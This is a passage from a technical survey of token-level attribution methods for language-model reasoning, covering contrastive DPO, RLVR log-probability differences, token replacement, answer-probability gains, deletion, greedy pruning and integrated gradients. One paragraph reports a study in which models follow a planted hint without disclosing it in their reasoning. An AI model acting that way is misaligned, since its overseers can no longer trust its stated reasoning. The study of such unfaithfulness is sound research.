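| DPO | 59.7 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 17.0 | 41.2 | 33.4 |
| RPO | 67.5 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 18.4 | 43.8 | 34.8 |
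| cDPO | 67.9 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 19.6 | 45.6 | 35.0 |

cDPO has the highest score in every column, but its lead over RPO is often small. On MATH500 with DeepSeek, it amounts to one problem out of 500. Lin and colleagues report p < 0.005 for all the cDPO results, which can't apply to a difference of one problem, so the test presumably used a weaker baseline.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right tokens. The weights reduce the total penalty on the wrong solution, which may help on its own. In the learning curves for Llama-3-8B, DPO made both correct and wrong solutions less probable, while cDPO made correct solutions more probable. Because s equals p wherever the two models agree, weights of 1 − p from the positive model alone might also work nearly as well. None of the baselines in the table tests either possibility.

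### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides a pair of models without any extra training, namely the base model and the trained one. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, score each token by the signed difference between its log-probabilities:

```
Δ = ln π_RL(token | text before it) − ln π_base(token | text before it)
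```

A positive Δ means training made the token more probable. In the head-of-state example, suppose training raised the probability of "2024" from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowered that of "2021" from 0.05 to 0.01. Then Δ is 0.04 nats for "2024" and −1.61 for "2021". Entropy and KL divergence each give one number for the position, so they can't show which year training made more probable.

Huang, Meng and colleagues compared text from the base models with text from the trained ones. The distributions of entropy and KL divergence looked almost the same for both, but Δ had a long negative tail in the base models' text and a long positive tail in the trained models' text. They treat this as evidence for the signed score, but roughly this result follows from the definition of Δ. The average of Δ over the tokens a trained model would write is the KL divergence from the trained model to the base, which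 is never negative. Its average over the base model's tokens is minus the KL divergence in the other direction, so it is never positive.

### The token-replacement test

Stronger evidence comes from a test that Huang, Meng and colleagues adapted from *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The base model writes the answer, with occasional substitutions from the trained model:

1. Sample the next token from the base model.
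2. If its Δ is below a threshold such as −0.5, discard it and sample from the trained model instead.
3. Continue from the resulting text with the base model.

A Δ of −0.5 means the trained model gives the token about 61% of the probability that the base model does. For comparison, other versions of the test replaced tokens where the base model's entropy was high, tokens where the KL divergence between the models was high, or randomly chosen tokens.

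The test used three pairs of models and the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with 32 responses per problem. The table shows how many tokens the Δ rule replaced to match, or nearly match, the trained model.

| Trained model | Tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacements | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 8.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| ORZ-32B | 10.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| UniReason-14B | 5.4% | 53.7% | 54.6% |

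Replacing tokens selected by entropy or divergence could also recover the trained model's accuracy, but it took more replacements, up to about 30% of tokens. In all three model pairs, Δ needed the fewest replacements, followed by divergence and then entropy. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly. The exact percentages are uncertain. For ORZ-32B, accuracy varied between 42.8% and 46.2% as the threshold changed, without a clear trend.

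Entropy may do worst because it favours the wrong tokens. At a replacement rate of about 8%, it often selected words such as "Thus" and "need", while the other two rules selected more mathematical symbols. Meng and colleagues also found that DAPO training changed some of the base model's confident predictions, which an entropy threshold would skip.

The Δ rule also has the advantage of examining the token the base model has just written. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence rule replaces every token at this position, and half of the replacements draw the same token again. The Δ rule intervenes only when the base model writes the second token. Overall, this produces the first token 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained model, and takes half as many replacements as the divergence rule. So some of the Δ rule's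 lead over the divergence rule comes from when it intervenes, even if both rules identify the same important positions.

Huang, Meng and colleagues also tried to exceed the trained model's accuracy. At the selected positions, they sampled from a distribution proportional to π_RL × (π_RL / π_base)^γ, which is Lin and colleagues' formula with γ in place of β. With γ at 0.05 or 0.1, accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher than the trained models' accuracy. They chose the settings on the same 30 problems they used to measure accuracy, so the true gain is probably smaller, though they also found gains on 272 science problems.

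### What subtraction removes and what it adds

If both models give a word a probability of 0.05, its surprisal is 3.00 nats but its Δ is 0. Subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's therefore removes much of the uncertainty about wording that distorts entropy and surprisal. It also hides mistakes that the models share, since Δ is also 0 when both give a wrong exponent in a formula a probability of 99.9%.

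The score depends on the choice of the second model, so researchers would get different lists of important tokens from the same base model. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and DAPO's were at about 83%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions than either.

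Lin and colleagues' negative model also learned from a harder mix of problems than their positive model, because models make more mistakes on hard problems. A token could therefore get a low score simply because it is common in hard problems.

Log-probability differences also exaggerate changes in improbable tokens. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, Δ is 3.00 nats, although the model will still rarely write it. An increase from 0.45 to 0.90 gives only 0.69 nats. Δ cannot exceed the token's surprisal under the base model, so ranking tokens by largest positive Δ favours those that were improbable under that model. Consistent with this, Huang, Meng and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest Δ had low probabilities both before and after training.

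### Disagreement between models and effect on the answer

A large Δ shows that training changed a token's probability, but the token may still have no effect on the answer. Training tends to favour the token that leads to more correct answers, which gives some reason to expect a connection. However, the model uses the same weights in every context, so a change that helped on other problems can also appear where the choice of token is irrelevant. Training also barely changes an influential choice if the base model almost always picks the same token there.

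In their original replacement test, Meng and colleagues inserted the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses, and the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses, wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions exceeded a threshold. This measure is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is always finite. The table gives results for AIME 2024 and counts only replacements that changed the token.

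| Trained model | Tokens inserted | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy without and with the insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | The trained model's, into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% and over 25% |
| SimpleRL | The base model's, into trained responses | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% and under 8.3% |
| DAPO | The trained model's, into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% and over 44% |
| DAPO | The base model's, into trained responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% and under 8.5% |

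These tokens clearly matter as a group, but most fall far short of the 20-point threshold for pivotal tokens individually. Inserting 280 of the DAPO model's tokens raised accuracy by about 36 points, an average of 0.13 points per token. Accuracy also changed gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more replacements. But averages over many responses would look much the same whether every replacement had a small effect or a few had large effects at different places in each response.

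Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context, and many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Meng and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning can depend on choices a human reader would consider equivalent. But some of the swaps may have been harmless and only appeared alongside the few harmful ones. Telling the harmless swaps from the harmful ones would require rollouts from both versions of each token.

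## The log-probability of the answer, measured as the reasoning grows

A researcher can use a single model to track the log-probability of a chosen answer as the reasoning grows. After each token of the reasoning, they interrupt the model, append a fixed prompt such as "The final answer is", and record the answer's log-probability. The token's score is the change since the previous reading. This measures how the answer's probability changes, whereas comparing two models only shows where their predictions differ. Token-level Marginal Utility, the score behind a training method called MUTO (ACL 2026), is a gain in log-probability of this kind.

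### How to compute the gains

Let x be the question, r₁, r₂, … the reasoning tokens, q the answer prompt and a the chosen answer, which may have several tokens. The answer log-probability L after t reasoning tokens, and the gain g of token t, are

```
L_t = ln P(a | x, r_1 … r_t, q) = Σ_k ln P(a_k | x, r_1 … r_t, q, a_1 … a_(k−1))
g_t = L_t − L_(t−1)
```

*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) ends the prompt with "\boxed{", the start of the command models usually use to box the answer to a mathematics problem. One control condition replaces the reasoning with random strings of the same length, which helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of having more text.

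The readings involve no sampling, so they have no sampling noise, and they take little compute. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, and the prompt and answer together have 12. If the software reuses its stored computations for the earlier text, the readings require processing about 12,000 extra tokens. Thirty rollouts from every position would require generating about 15 million tokens.

Researchers can also measure the answer's log-probability only at the end of each reasoning step. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to reward individual steps in training, and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. This makes questions with long and short answers more comparable, but doesn't change the ranking of steps within one question if the answer stays fixed. With 8 questions, 8 responses to each and 20 steps per response,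 the method needs 1,280 measurements. Measuring after every token would take 32,000 if each response had 500 tokens.

### Token gains add up to sentence gains

When a researcher adds up the gains of consecutive tokens, every reading between the first and the last cancels out:

```
g_i + … + g_j = L_j − L_(i−1)
```

The gains of a sentence's tokens form a telescoping sum, so the sentence's gain equals their total and can be computed from two measurements of the answer's log-probability, one before the sentence and one after it.

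Suppose a model writes "So the total isn't 44 but 42", where 42 is the answer. In this invented example, the answer's log-probability is −2.0 before the sentence, −3.5 after "44" and −0.2 after "42". It falls by 1.5 nats up to "44" and then rises by 3.3, so the whole sentence raises it by 1.8. Most of the 3.3-nat rise comes at "42", so "42" seems to contribute more than the whole sentence, but part of that rise only reverses the fall at "44". The fall may have occurred only because the prompt interrupted the sentence halfway.

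Sentence gains remove such fluctuations, but they also hide real changes. If one token introduces an error and another in the same sentence corrects it, the sentence's gain may be close to zero. Token gains would show both changes, whereas pivotal token search can skip a segment whose changes cancel out. Token gains would also give the correction as much credit as a token that made the same progress without an earlier error.

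### Exaggerated gains near zero and saturation near one

The table shows an invented example in which the answer's probability starts at 0.000001 and rises with each of four tokens. The last column uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Token | Answer probability after it | Gain in log-probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 4.6 nats | 0.0001 | 4.6 |
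| Second | 0.3 | 8.0 nats | 0.30 | 8.4 |
| Third | 0.95 | 1.15 nats | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 0.999 | 0.05 nats | 0.05 | 4.0 |

The first token accounts for a third of the total gain in log-probability, although after it the model would still give this answer only once in 10,000 attempts. The third token makes the answer nearly certain, but its gain in log-probability is only a quarter of the first token's. Ranking the tokens by gain in probability instead puts the third token at the top and the first at the bottom.

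The reason is easiest to see when the answer is a single token. If its logit rises by a small amount δ while the other logits stay the same, then

```
change in ln p          ≈ (1 − p) δ
change in p             ≈ p (1 − p) δ
change in ln(p/(1 − p)) = δ
```

When the answer's probability is near zero, a change in its logit changes the log-probability by almost the same amount, even if the answer remains very unlikely. Any text that makes numbers of roughly the right size more likely could therefore produce a large gain in log-probability. When the probability is near one, the log-probability barely changes, and its gradients shrink for the same reason, as the next section explains. For a given change in the logit, probability changes little at both ends, while log-odds change by the same amount everywhere.

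Gains in probability are the most natural choice for finding tokens that change the outcome, since they are on the same scale as shares of rollouts. Log-odds are better if rare errors matter. For example, the fourth token cuts the chance of another answer from 5% to 0.1%, which is a small change in probability and log-probability but a large one in log-odds.

Saturation also limits how much credit the later part of a trace can get. Once the answer has a probability of 0.95, all remaining tokens together can add at most about 0.05 nats. A careful check after that point that finds no error will therefore get almost no credit, even if it would have caught one.

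A question can start close to this limit if the model already knows the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares answers to forecasting questions with and without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, the model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning. Reasoning still made the leading candidate more probable on about two thirds of questions, so a matching first answer was not necessarily certain.

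### Which answer to score

The forecasting results also show why it matters which answer is scored. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The correct answer was usually not among the candidates. Its score in such a trace would mostly record changes in a probability near zero, where log-probability gains are least meaningful. Scoring the wrong answer instead would show how the model became more confident in it.

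*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* scores the verified answer, on the grounds that scoring the model's own answer would measure agreement with its own prediction instead of progress towards the correct answer. That is the right choice for a reward, but to find out what led to a wrong answer, a researcher needs to score the answer the model gave.

The score also depends on the wording of the answer, as with "King Charles" and "Charles III" earlier. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* accounts for this by taking the highest score among several accepted wordings, though its main experiments use only one wording.

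*CALM* (2026), a paper on cutting unnecessary reasoning, instead has the model write a short trial answer after each step. It compares these answers without regard to capitalization, spacing or formatting. This removes some differences in wording, but the comparison gives no information while the answer stays the same. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the trial answer stayed the same for four steps in a row at some point on 633 of 675 competition problems. Log-probabilities could still have changed during those steps.

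### Reasoning that lowers rival answers

Tracking only one answer can also miss a change among the others. Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and a token changes them to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The gain for A is zero, although the most likely answer has changed from B to C. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) avoids this on multiple-choice questions by applying a softmax to the logits of all four options after each step, which gives a full distribution over them.

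Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, give evidence that reasoning affects rival answers as well as the one the model gives. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Models often switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava asked whether the hint still affected the answer partly through the reasoning, or only directly.

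To separate the two, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs. Let x be the original question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the reasoning that the model wrote for each. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then

```
direct effect   = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)
```

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out and inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it.

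With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The reasoning also lowered the combined probability of the other options. In several cases, the reasoning affected these options more than the hint did directly, and this was more common than for the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning can change an answer by making the other options less likely, as well as by making the chosen one more likely.

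The first part, that the reasoning carries some of the hint's effect, is convincing, but the second is harder to establish from probabilities. If the options' probabilities add up to 1, the rivals together lose exactly what the hinted option gains, so the two measurements contain the same information. They can differ only because the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't options. Lowering every rival's logit by 1 also has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the hinted option's logit by 1, if all other tokens have negligible probability. Measuring each rival separately would at least show which ones the reasoning ruled out.

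The direction of the effect also varies by model, so an analysis can't assume that reasoning always supports the hinted answer. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, inserting the reasoning written after a hint in the question's metadata made the hinted option less likely on both datasets tested.

### What happens when the prompt interrupts the model

Each measurement shows how likely the model would be to give the answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point. In the cubic-roots example, the word "negative" more than doubled GPT-4o's chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. Forcing an answer right after "negative" would probably have shown a much smaller change, because GPT-4o hadn't yet worked out the product. Forced answers would then attribute most of the gain to the tokens that completed the calculation, while rollouts attribute it to the earlier choice of "negative". The section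 on Thought Anchors discusses this weakness of forced answers further.

The log-probability of an answer can also rise only because the model has become more likely to stop reasoning and answer. Suppose that, shortly after the reasoning starts, options A and B have probabilities of only 0.02 and 0.01 because the model is much more likely to continue reasoning. Later they have 0.60 and 0.30. The log-probability of A has risen by 3.4 nats, but A is still twice as likely as B. Comparing the options with each other, as in *Reasoning Theater*, removes this effect. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) instead reduces it by inserting, before the answer prompt, the marker that normally ends the reasoning.

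*GeneralThinker* (2026) lets the model finish its response, then replaces the answer in the box with the correct one and measures the log-probability of that replacement. This measures the correct answer where the model would naturally give one, but it produces only one value per response, so it can't divide the credit among tokens.

The answer may also become more probable only because the model copies it from the reasoning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tests this by removing every sentence that states the answer, then asking the model for it. Most of the benefit of the reasoning remained, and the useful information was spread across the text. Another test replaced cues to the correct answer with cues to a wrong one, and the model followed the wrong cues only about 6% to 8% of the time. Copying therefore explains little of the overall gain, though it could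 still explain the gain from a particular token.

### Deleting tokens from a finished trace

When gains in the answer's log-probability are measured as the trace grows, the first token to provide a piece of information gets the credit. Deleting that token from the finished trace and measuring again shows whether the log-probability still depends on it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Echoes within the Reasoning* while developing a method for hiding ownership marks in a model's reasoning. They kept the answer prompt the same so that differences in answer format would not affect the comparison.

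The experiments covered three models and four datasets, with 1,000 samples for each combination. The largest reported drop from deleting one token ranged across these combinations from 0.01 to 0.48 nats for reasoning tokens and from 0.95 to 3.72 nats for tokens in the final answer text. At most 0.6% of reasoning tokens passed the threshold for being critical, compared with at least 13.8% of answer tokens.

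The comparison favours answer tokens because the answer text is short and contains the string that the researchers score. The small drops for reasoning tokens also don't mean that the reasoning is unnecessary. Suppose a trace states an intermediate result twice, and the answer has a probability of 0.99 if at least one statement is present and 0.10 if neither is. Deleting either statement has no effect because the other remains, but deleting both lowers the log-probability by 2.29 nats. If the log-probability were measured as the trace grows, the first statement would get all the credit.

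Lu and colleagues also masked random fractions of the text. The answer's log-probability fell gradually as they masked more of the reasoning but sharply when they masked parts of the answer text. The gradual fall fits with the reasoning being redundant, since masking many tokens at once leaves fewer copies of the same information.

### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, handle redundancy by deleting tokens one at a time and recalculating the scores after every deletion. Their method, greedy pruning, works as follows:

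1. For each remaining reasoning token, compute the log-likelihood of the text without it.
2. Permanently delete the token whose removal leaves the highest log-likelihood.
3. Repeat until only the desired share of the tokens remains.

The method ranks tokens by the order in which it deletes them, with the least important first. In the example with two statements, it could delete one with almost no drop in log-probability, but deleting the other after that would cause a large drop. Which one it deletes first may be arbitrary, so a low rank doesn't mean that a token contributed nothing.

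Singh and Hakkani-Tür tried two versions of the log-likelihood. With Q as the question, R as the remaining reasoning and A as the answer, they are

```
answer-only: ln P(A | Q, R)
joint:       ln P(R, A | Q)
```

The main experiments used the joint version, which measures more than influence on the answer because deleting a token also removes that token's own log-probability from the sum. If a token has a surprisal of 3 nats, deleting it raises the joint log-likelihood unless the log-probability of the later text falls by at least 3 nats. The method therefore tends to remove surprising words that the later text doesn't depend on.

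On 1,000 traces for GSM8K, pronouns and other referring words were among the first tokens removed. Verbal descriptions of arithmetic, such as "half" and "remaining", were also removed sooner than average, while digits and equations were mostly kept. The answer-only version removed tokens in a similar order, but the differences between types of words were much smaller. Much of the pattern therefore comes from keeping the reasoning itself probable, and less from the effect on the answer.

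#### Training students on the shortened traces

To test whether the remaining tokens were useful, Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker student models on the pruned traces. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote and pruned the traces, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were the students. They compared greedy pruning with four other ways of choosing tokens:

- **TokenSkip** uses the importance scores from LLMLingua-2, the model trained on GPT-4's labels.
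- **H2O** keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from later ones.
- **Surprisal** deletes the most predictable tokens first.
- **Uniform** deletes tokens at random.

When traces were the same length, students trained on greedily pruned ones were the most accurate on school-level arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions from many subjects. Pruning by surprisal did badly when it removed many tokens, probably because it deleted predictable calculations. Deleting improbable tokens also failed in the work by Zeng and colleagues described earlier. These results suggest that a token's own probability is a poor guide to what a shortened trace should keep.

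Students trained on shortened traces also wrote shorter reasoning. On GSM8K, those trained on traces with 30% of the tokens removed used 134 tokens on average, compared with 189 for those trained on complete traces.

The answer-only version produced less accurate students than the joint version, even though it measures influence on the answer more directly. The students' accuracy therefore can't confirm that the joint ranking measures this influence. Using Llama-2-7B to choose the deletions reduced accuracy even more and changed which kinds of words survived, so the ranking depends on the scoring model as well as the text.

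#### Broken text and changing ranks

Like other deletion methods, this one produces unnatural text. After 30% of the tokens were removed, another language model found minor damage, such as missing punctuation, in 96.1% of traces, but judged that 94.5% still had all the important quantities. The text was thus mostly usable for training, but its log-likelihood reflects broken grammar as well as missing information. Singh and Hakkani-Tür say that the ranks don't causally explain how the model reached its answer. They tested only traces with correct answers, so it isn't clear whether the method would find the source of an error.

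A token's importance changed as other tokens were deleted. A ranking computed from the complete trace predicted later deletions less well than one computed more recently from the remaining tokens. Testing each token once in the complete trace therefore isn't enough to reproduce the pruning order.

Recalculating the scores takes a lot of compute. Removing 30% of a 250-token trace requires about 16,000 likelihood calculations, and pruning about 8,000 such traces took around 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Singh and Hakkani-Tür consider the method practical for traces of up to about 500 tokens, but many reasoning models write far longer ones.

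Attention may provide an approximation with less compute. A small neural network was trained on only 200 examples to predict the log-likelihood after each deletion from the average attention that a token received from later tokens, with a separate average for each attention head. On 1,000 new examples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual values. This correlation is strong, but it is with the log-likelihoods, and the pruning order also depends on how they change after each deletion. Simply adding up the attention isn't enough either, since H2O does this and produced less accurate students than greedy pruning.

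## Gradients of a later token's probability, and why they saturate

Deleting tokens one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each token. A gradient scores every earlier token with one forward and one backward pass, but the score can be close to zero for a token that the prediction depends on. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) demonstrated this problem, known as saturation, in next-word prediction.

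Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer, trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Like a transformer, an LSTM represents each input word by an embedding, a list of numbers. The researchers took the first ten words from each of 20 sections of the test data and multiplied their embeddings by a factor α that rose from 0 to 1. In all but one case, the probability of the next word started near zero, changed in the middle of the range and levelled off around α = 1. The exception was the symbol for words outside the vocabulary, whose probability probably started high because so many rare words share it.

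At α = 1, shrinking the embeddings a little barely changes the prediction, but shrinking them to zero removes it. A gradient measures only the effect of the small change.

### From a gradient to one score per token

The gradient for a token has one number for each number in its embedding. Each gives the rate at which the output would change if that part of the embedding increased slightly. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to turn these numbers into one score. With e_i as the embedding of token i and g_i as its gradient, they are

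```
gradient norm        = ‖g_i‖ = √( Σ_k g_ik² )
gradient times input = g_i · e_i = Σ_k g_ik e_ik
```

Suppose a word with the embedding (2, −1) appears twice in a text, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5) at the first occurrence and (0.3, −0.4) at the second. The gradient norms are 0.58 and 0.50, so the first occurrence ranks slightly higher. Gradient times input is 0.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

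The gradient's norm measures how sensitive the output is to a token's embedding. It is never negative, so it doesn't indicate whether the token raises or lowers the output. Gradient times input can be positive or negative, and it estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly with the embedding.

The gradient-times-input scores of all the tokens add up to the slope of the Penn Treebank curves at α = 1. A flat curve therefore means the scores sum to about zero. Large positive and negative scores could cancel, but in the examples Sundararajan and colleagues published, the individual scores were tiny too.

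### The gradient of a log-probability

One source of saturation is the softmax at the model's output. At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of token i and its derivatives with respect to the logits are

```
ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

∂ ln p_i / ∂z_i = 1 − p_i
∂ ln p_i / ∂z_j = −p_j        for every rival token j
```

The log-probability log p_i is z_i minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Its derivative with respect to z_i is 1 − p_i because raising z_i by a small amount also raises the logarithm of the sum by p_i times that amount. Raising another token's logit changes only the sum.

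| Probability of the target | Derivative of ln p for its own logit | Rivals' derivatives, added up | Derivative of p for its own logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Let p be the target token's probability. With respect to any earlier token's embedding, the gradient of ln p is exactly 1 − p times the gradient of the target's log-odds, and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9999, the gradient of ln p therefore shrinks by a factor of 5,000 relative to the gradient of the log-odds.

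Saturation at the output shrinks every earlier token's gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank for a single prediction. It matters when researchers compare or add gradients from different predictions. In an answer of several tokens, the uncertain tokens dominate the total, and those with a probability of 0.9999 contribute almost nothing.

Saturation inside the network is more harmful, since it can affect some tokens more than others. In the Penn Treebank results, for example, the LSTM gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The output softmax is far from saturated at that probability, but the largest gradient score for any of the four words was only 0.0054. Sundararajan and colleagues also found saturation inside an image classifier, where the raw scores before the softmax levelled off.

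### Two redundant cues

Redundant information is a common reason for a flat output. The trace in the previous section that stated an intermediate result twice can serve as an example again, with new invented probabilities. Let a and b equal 1 when the statements are present and 0 when they are missing:

```
p = sigmoid(10a + 10b − 5),   where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

| Statements present | Probability of the answer |
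|---|---|
| Both | 0.9999997 |
| One | 0.993 |
| Neither | 0.007 |

With both statements present, the gradient of p with respect to each is 10p(1 − p), or about 0.000003. Linear extrapolation from these gradients predicts that removing both statements would lower p by 0.000006. Removing both actually lowers p by 0.993, and removing only one lowers it by less than 0.007.

The gradient of the log-odds would solve the problem here, since it is 10 for each statement. That works only because this model adds the two cues before its one nonlinear step. If an earlier layer had merged them into a single signal that either cue could switch on fully, the log-odds would be flat too.

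### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to average the gradient over the whole path from an uninformative input to the real one. They called the method integrated gradients. The uninformative input is the baseline, which in their language experiment was a set of embeddings scaled down to zero. If F is the model's output, e the real embeddings and e′ the baseline, then

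```
IG_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_(e_i) F( e′ + α(e − e′) ) dα
     ≈ (e_i − e′_i) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1…m) ∇_(e_i) F( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) )
```

The second line approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. The exact scores add up to F(e) − F(e′), the difference in output between the real input and the baseline.

With the two cues and a baseline of a = b = 0, the probability along the path is p = sigmoid(20α − 5). About 90% of the rise in probability comes between α = 0.1 and α = 0.4, where the gradients are large. The cues are interchangeable, so each gets half of the total rise of 0.993, a score of 0.497.

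Each point takes one forward and one backward pass. Ten points give 0.491 for each cue, which is close enough for most purposes, but two points give only 0.033 because both miss the steep part. The error shows up in the total, which is 0.066 instead of 0.993. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, using 50 points takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while deleting each token separately takes 1,000 forward passes.

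On the Penn Treebank example, the two methods gave very different scores for the prediction of "than":

| Word | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |

Integrated gradients attribute the prediction mostly to "more", which makes sense because "than" often follows it. The ordinary gradient ranks "claimed" first and gives "more" a slightly negative score. In a second example, the LSTM predicts a repetition of the rare token "ual". Integrated gradients rank the token's first occurrence highest, while ordinary gradients rank "after" highest. The researchers judged both examples by eye and did not remove any words to check the scores.

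#### What the scores leave out

Integrated gradients can't show how tokens work together, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the constant in the two-cue model from −5 to −15 makes both cues necessary. The probability is then 0.993 with both cues, 0.007 with one and almost zero with neither. Each cue still gets 0.497, so a researcher couldn't tell from the scores whether removing one cue would leave the answer likely or make it very unlikely.

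The scores also depend on the baseline. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give an example where the output is zero at the baseline, the input and every point between them, so integrated gradients are zero. Moving further in the same direction would eventually raise the output. The input and the baseline produce the same output, so there is no difference to explain, although they count this as a failure of the method. A more practical difficulty with text is that the points along the path are mixtures of embeddings that match no real token, and the model's behaviour there may be unrepresentative.

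### Saturation and noise

Ferrando and colleagues mention integrated gradients and SmoothGrad as methods for filtering noisy gradients. Noise is a separate problem from saturation. A saturated gradient is small everywhere near the input, whereas a noisy gradient changes erratically between nearby points, so its value at the input may be large and misleading.

Take the function f(x) = 0.3x + 0.001 sin(1000x). It rises steadily apart from a ripple too small to matter, but its slope varies between −0.7 and 1.3 depending on the exact value of x. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with a little random noise ε added:

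```
SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) Σ_(k=1…n) ∇_(e_i) F(e + ε_k)
```

With 50 copies and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average slope of f is 0.3, give or take about 0.1, because the ripple mostly cancels out.

The same amount of averaging barely raises the gradient for the two cues. Even with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, all the noisy copies lie on the flat part of the curve, so the average gradient rises only from 0.000003 to about 0.000008. A standard deviation of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.07, because some copies would reach the steep part. But noise that large changes each cue by half its value, so the score would no longer describe inputs close to the real one.

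### Saturation inside attention

Transformers also have a softmax inside each attention head. The head scores every earlier position, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, which carry information from those positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that redundancy can make gradients vanish here too.

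If a_j is the attention score of position j, s_j its weight, and g_j the gradient of an output logit z with respect to that weight, then the softmax derivative gives

```
∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)
```

When two positions carry the same information, g_j and g_k are equal and their term is zero. Positions with different information contribute little if their weights are small.

Suppose three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. Removing the first position lowers the output only to 0.993, because the softmax shifts its weight to the second. Removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient of the output with respect to either of the first two scores is about 0.0017. Edin and colleagues call this shift in weight attention self-repair. With their detection rule, they found it in every input they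 tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's predictions alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. **Softmax temperature.** It recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 before taking their gradient. In the example, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039, and the product that determines the gradient rises from 0.0017 to 0.019.
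2. **Layer normalization.** This operation rescales a layer's internal values to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
3. **Products.** If two factors depend on the same input, gradient times input counts the input twice. With factors of 4x and 5x at x = 3, the product is 180 but the estimate is 360. GIM halves the gradient at such points.

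Edin and colleagues explain the temperature change as an approximation to changing several attention scores together. This explanation is incomplete because the gradient for a joint change is the sum of the separate gradients, which is also close to zero in the example. The size of the change matters more. Large reductions in both scores would shift weight to the third position, and a higher temperature has a similar effect.

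#### How well GIM ranks tokens

Edin and colleagues tested the resulting token scores on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six classification datasets, covering question answering, fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech. They replaced tokens with whitespace and measured the average fall in the output relative to its original value. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced first, so lower is better. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the six datasets. AttnLRP is another method that modifies the backward pass.

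| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
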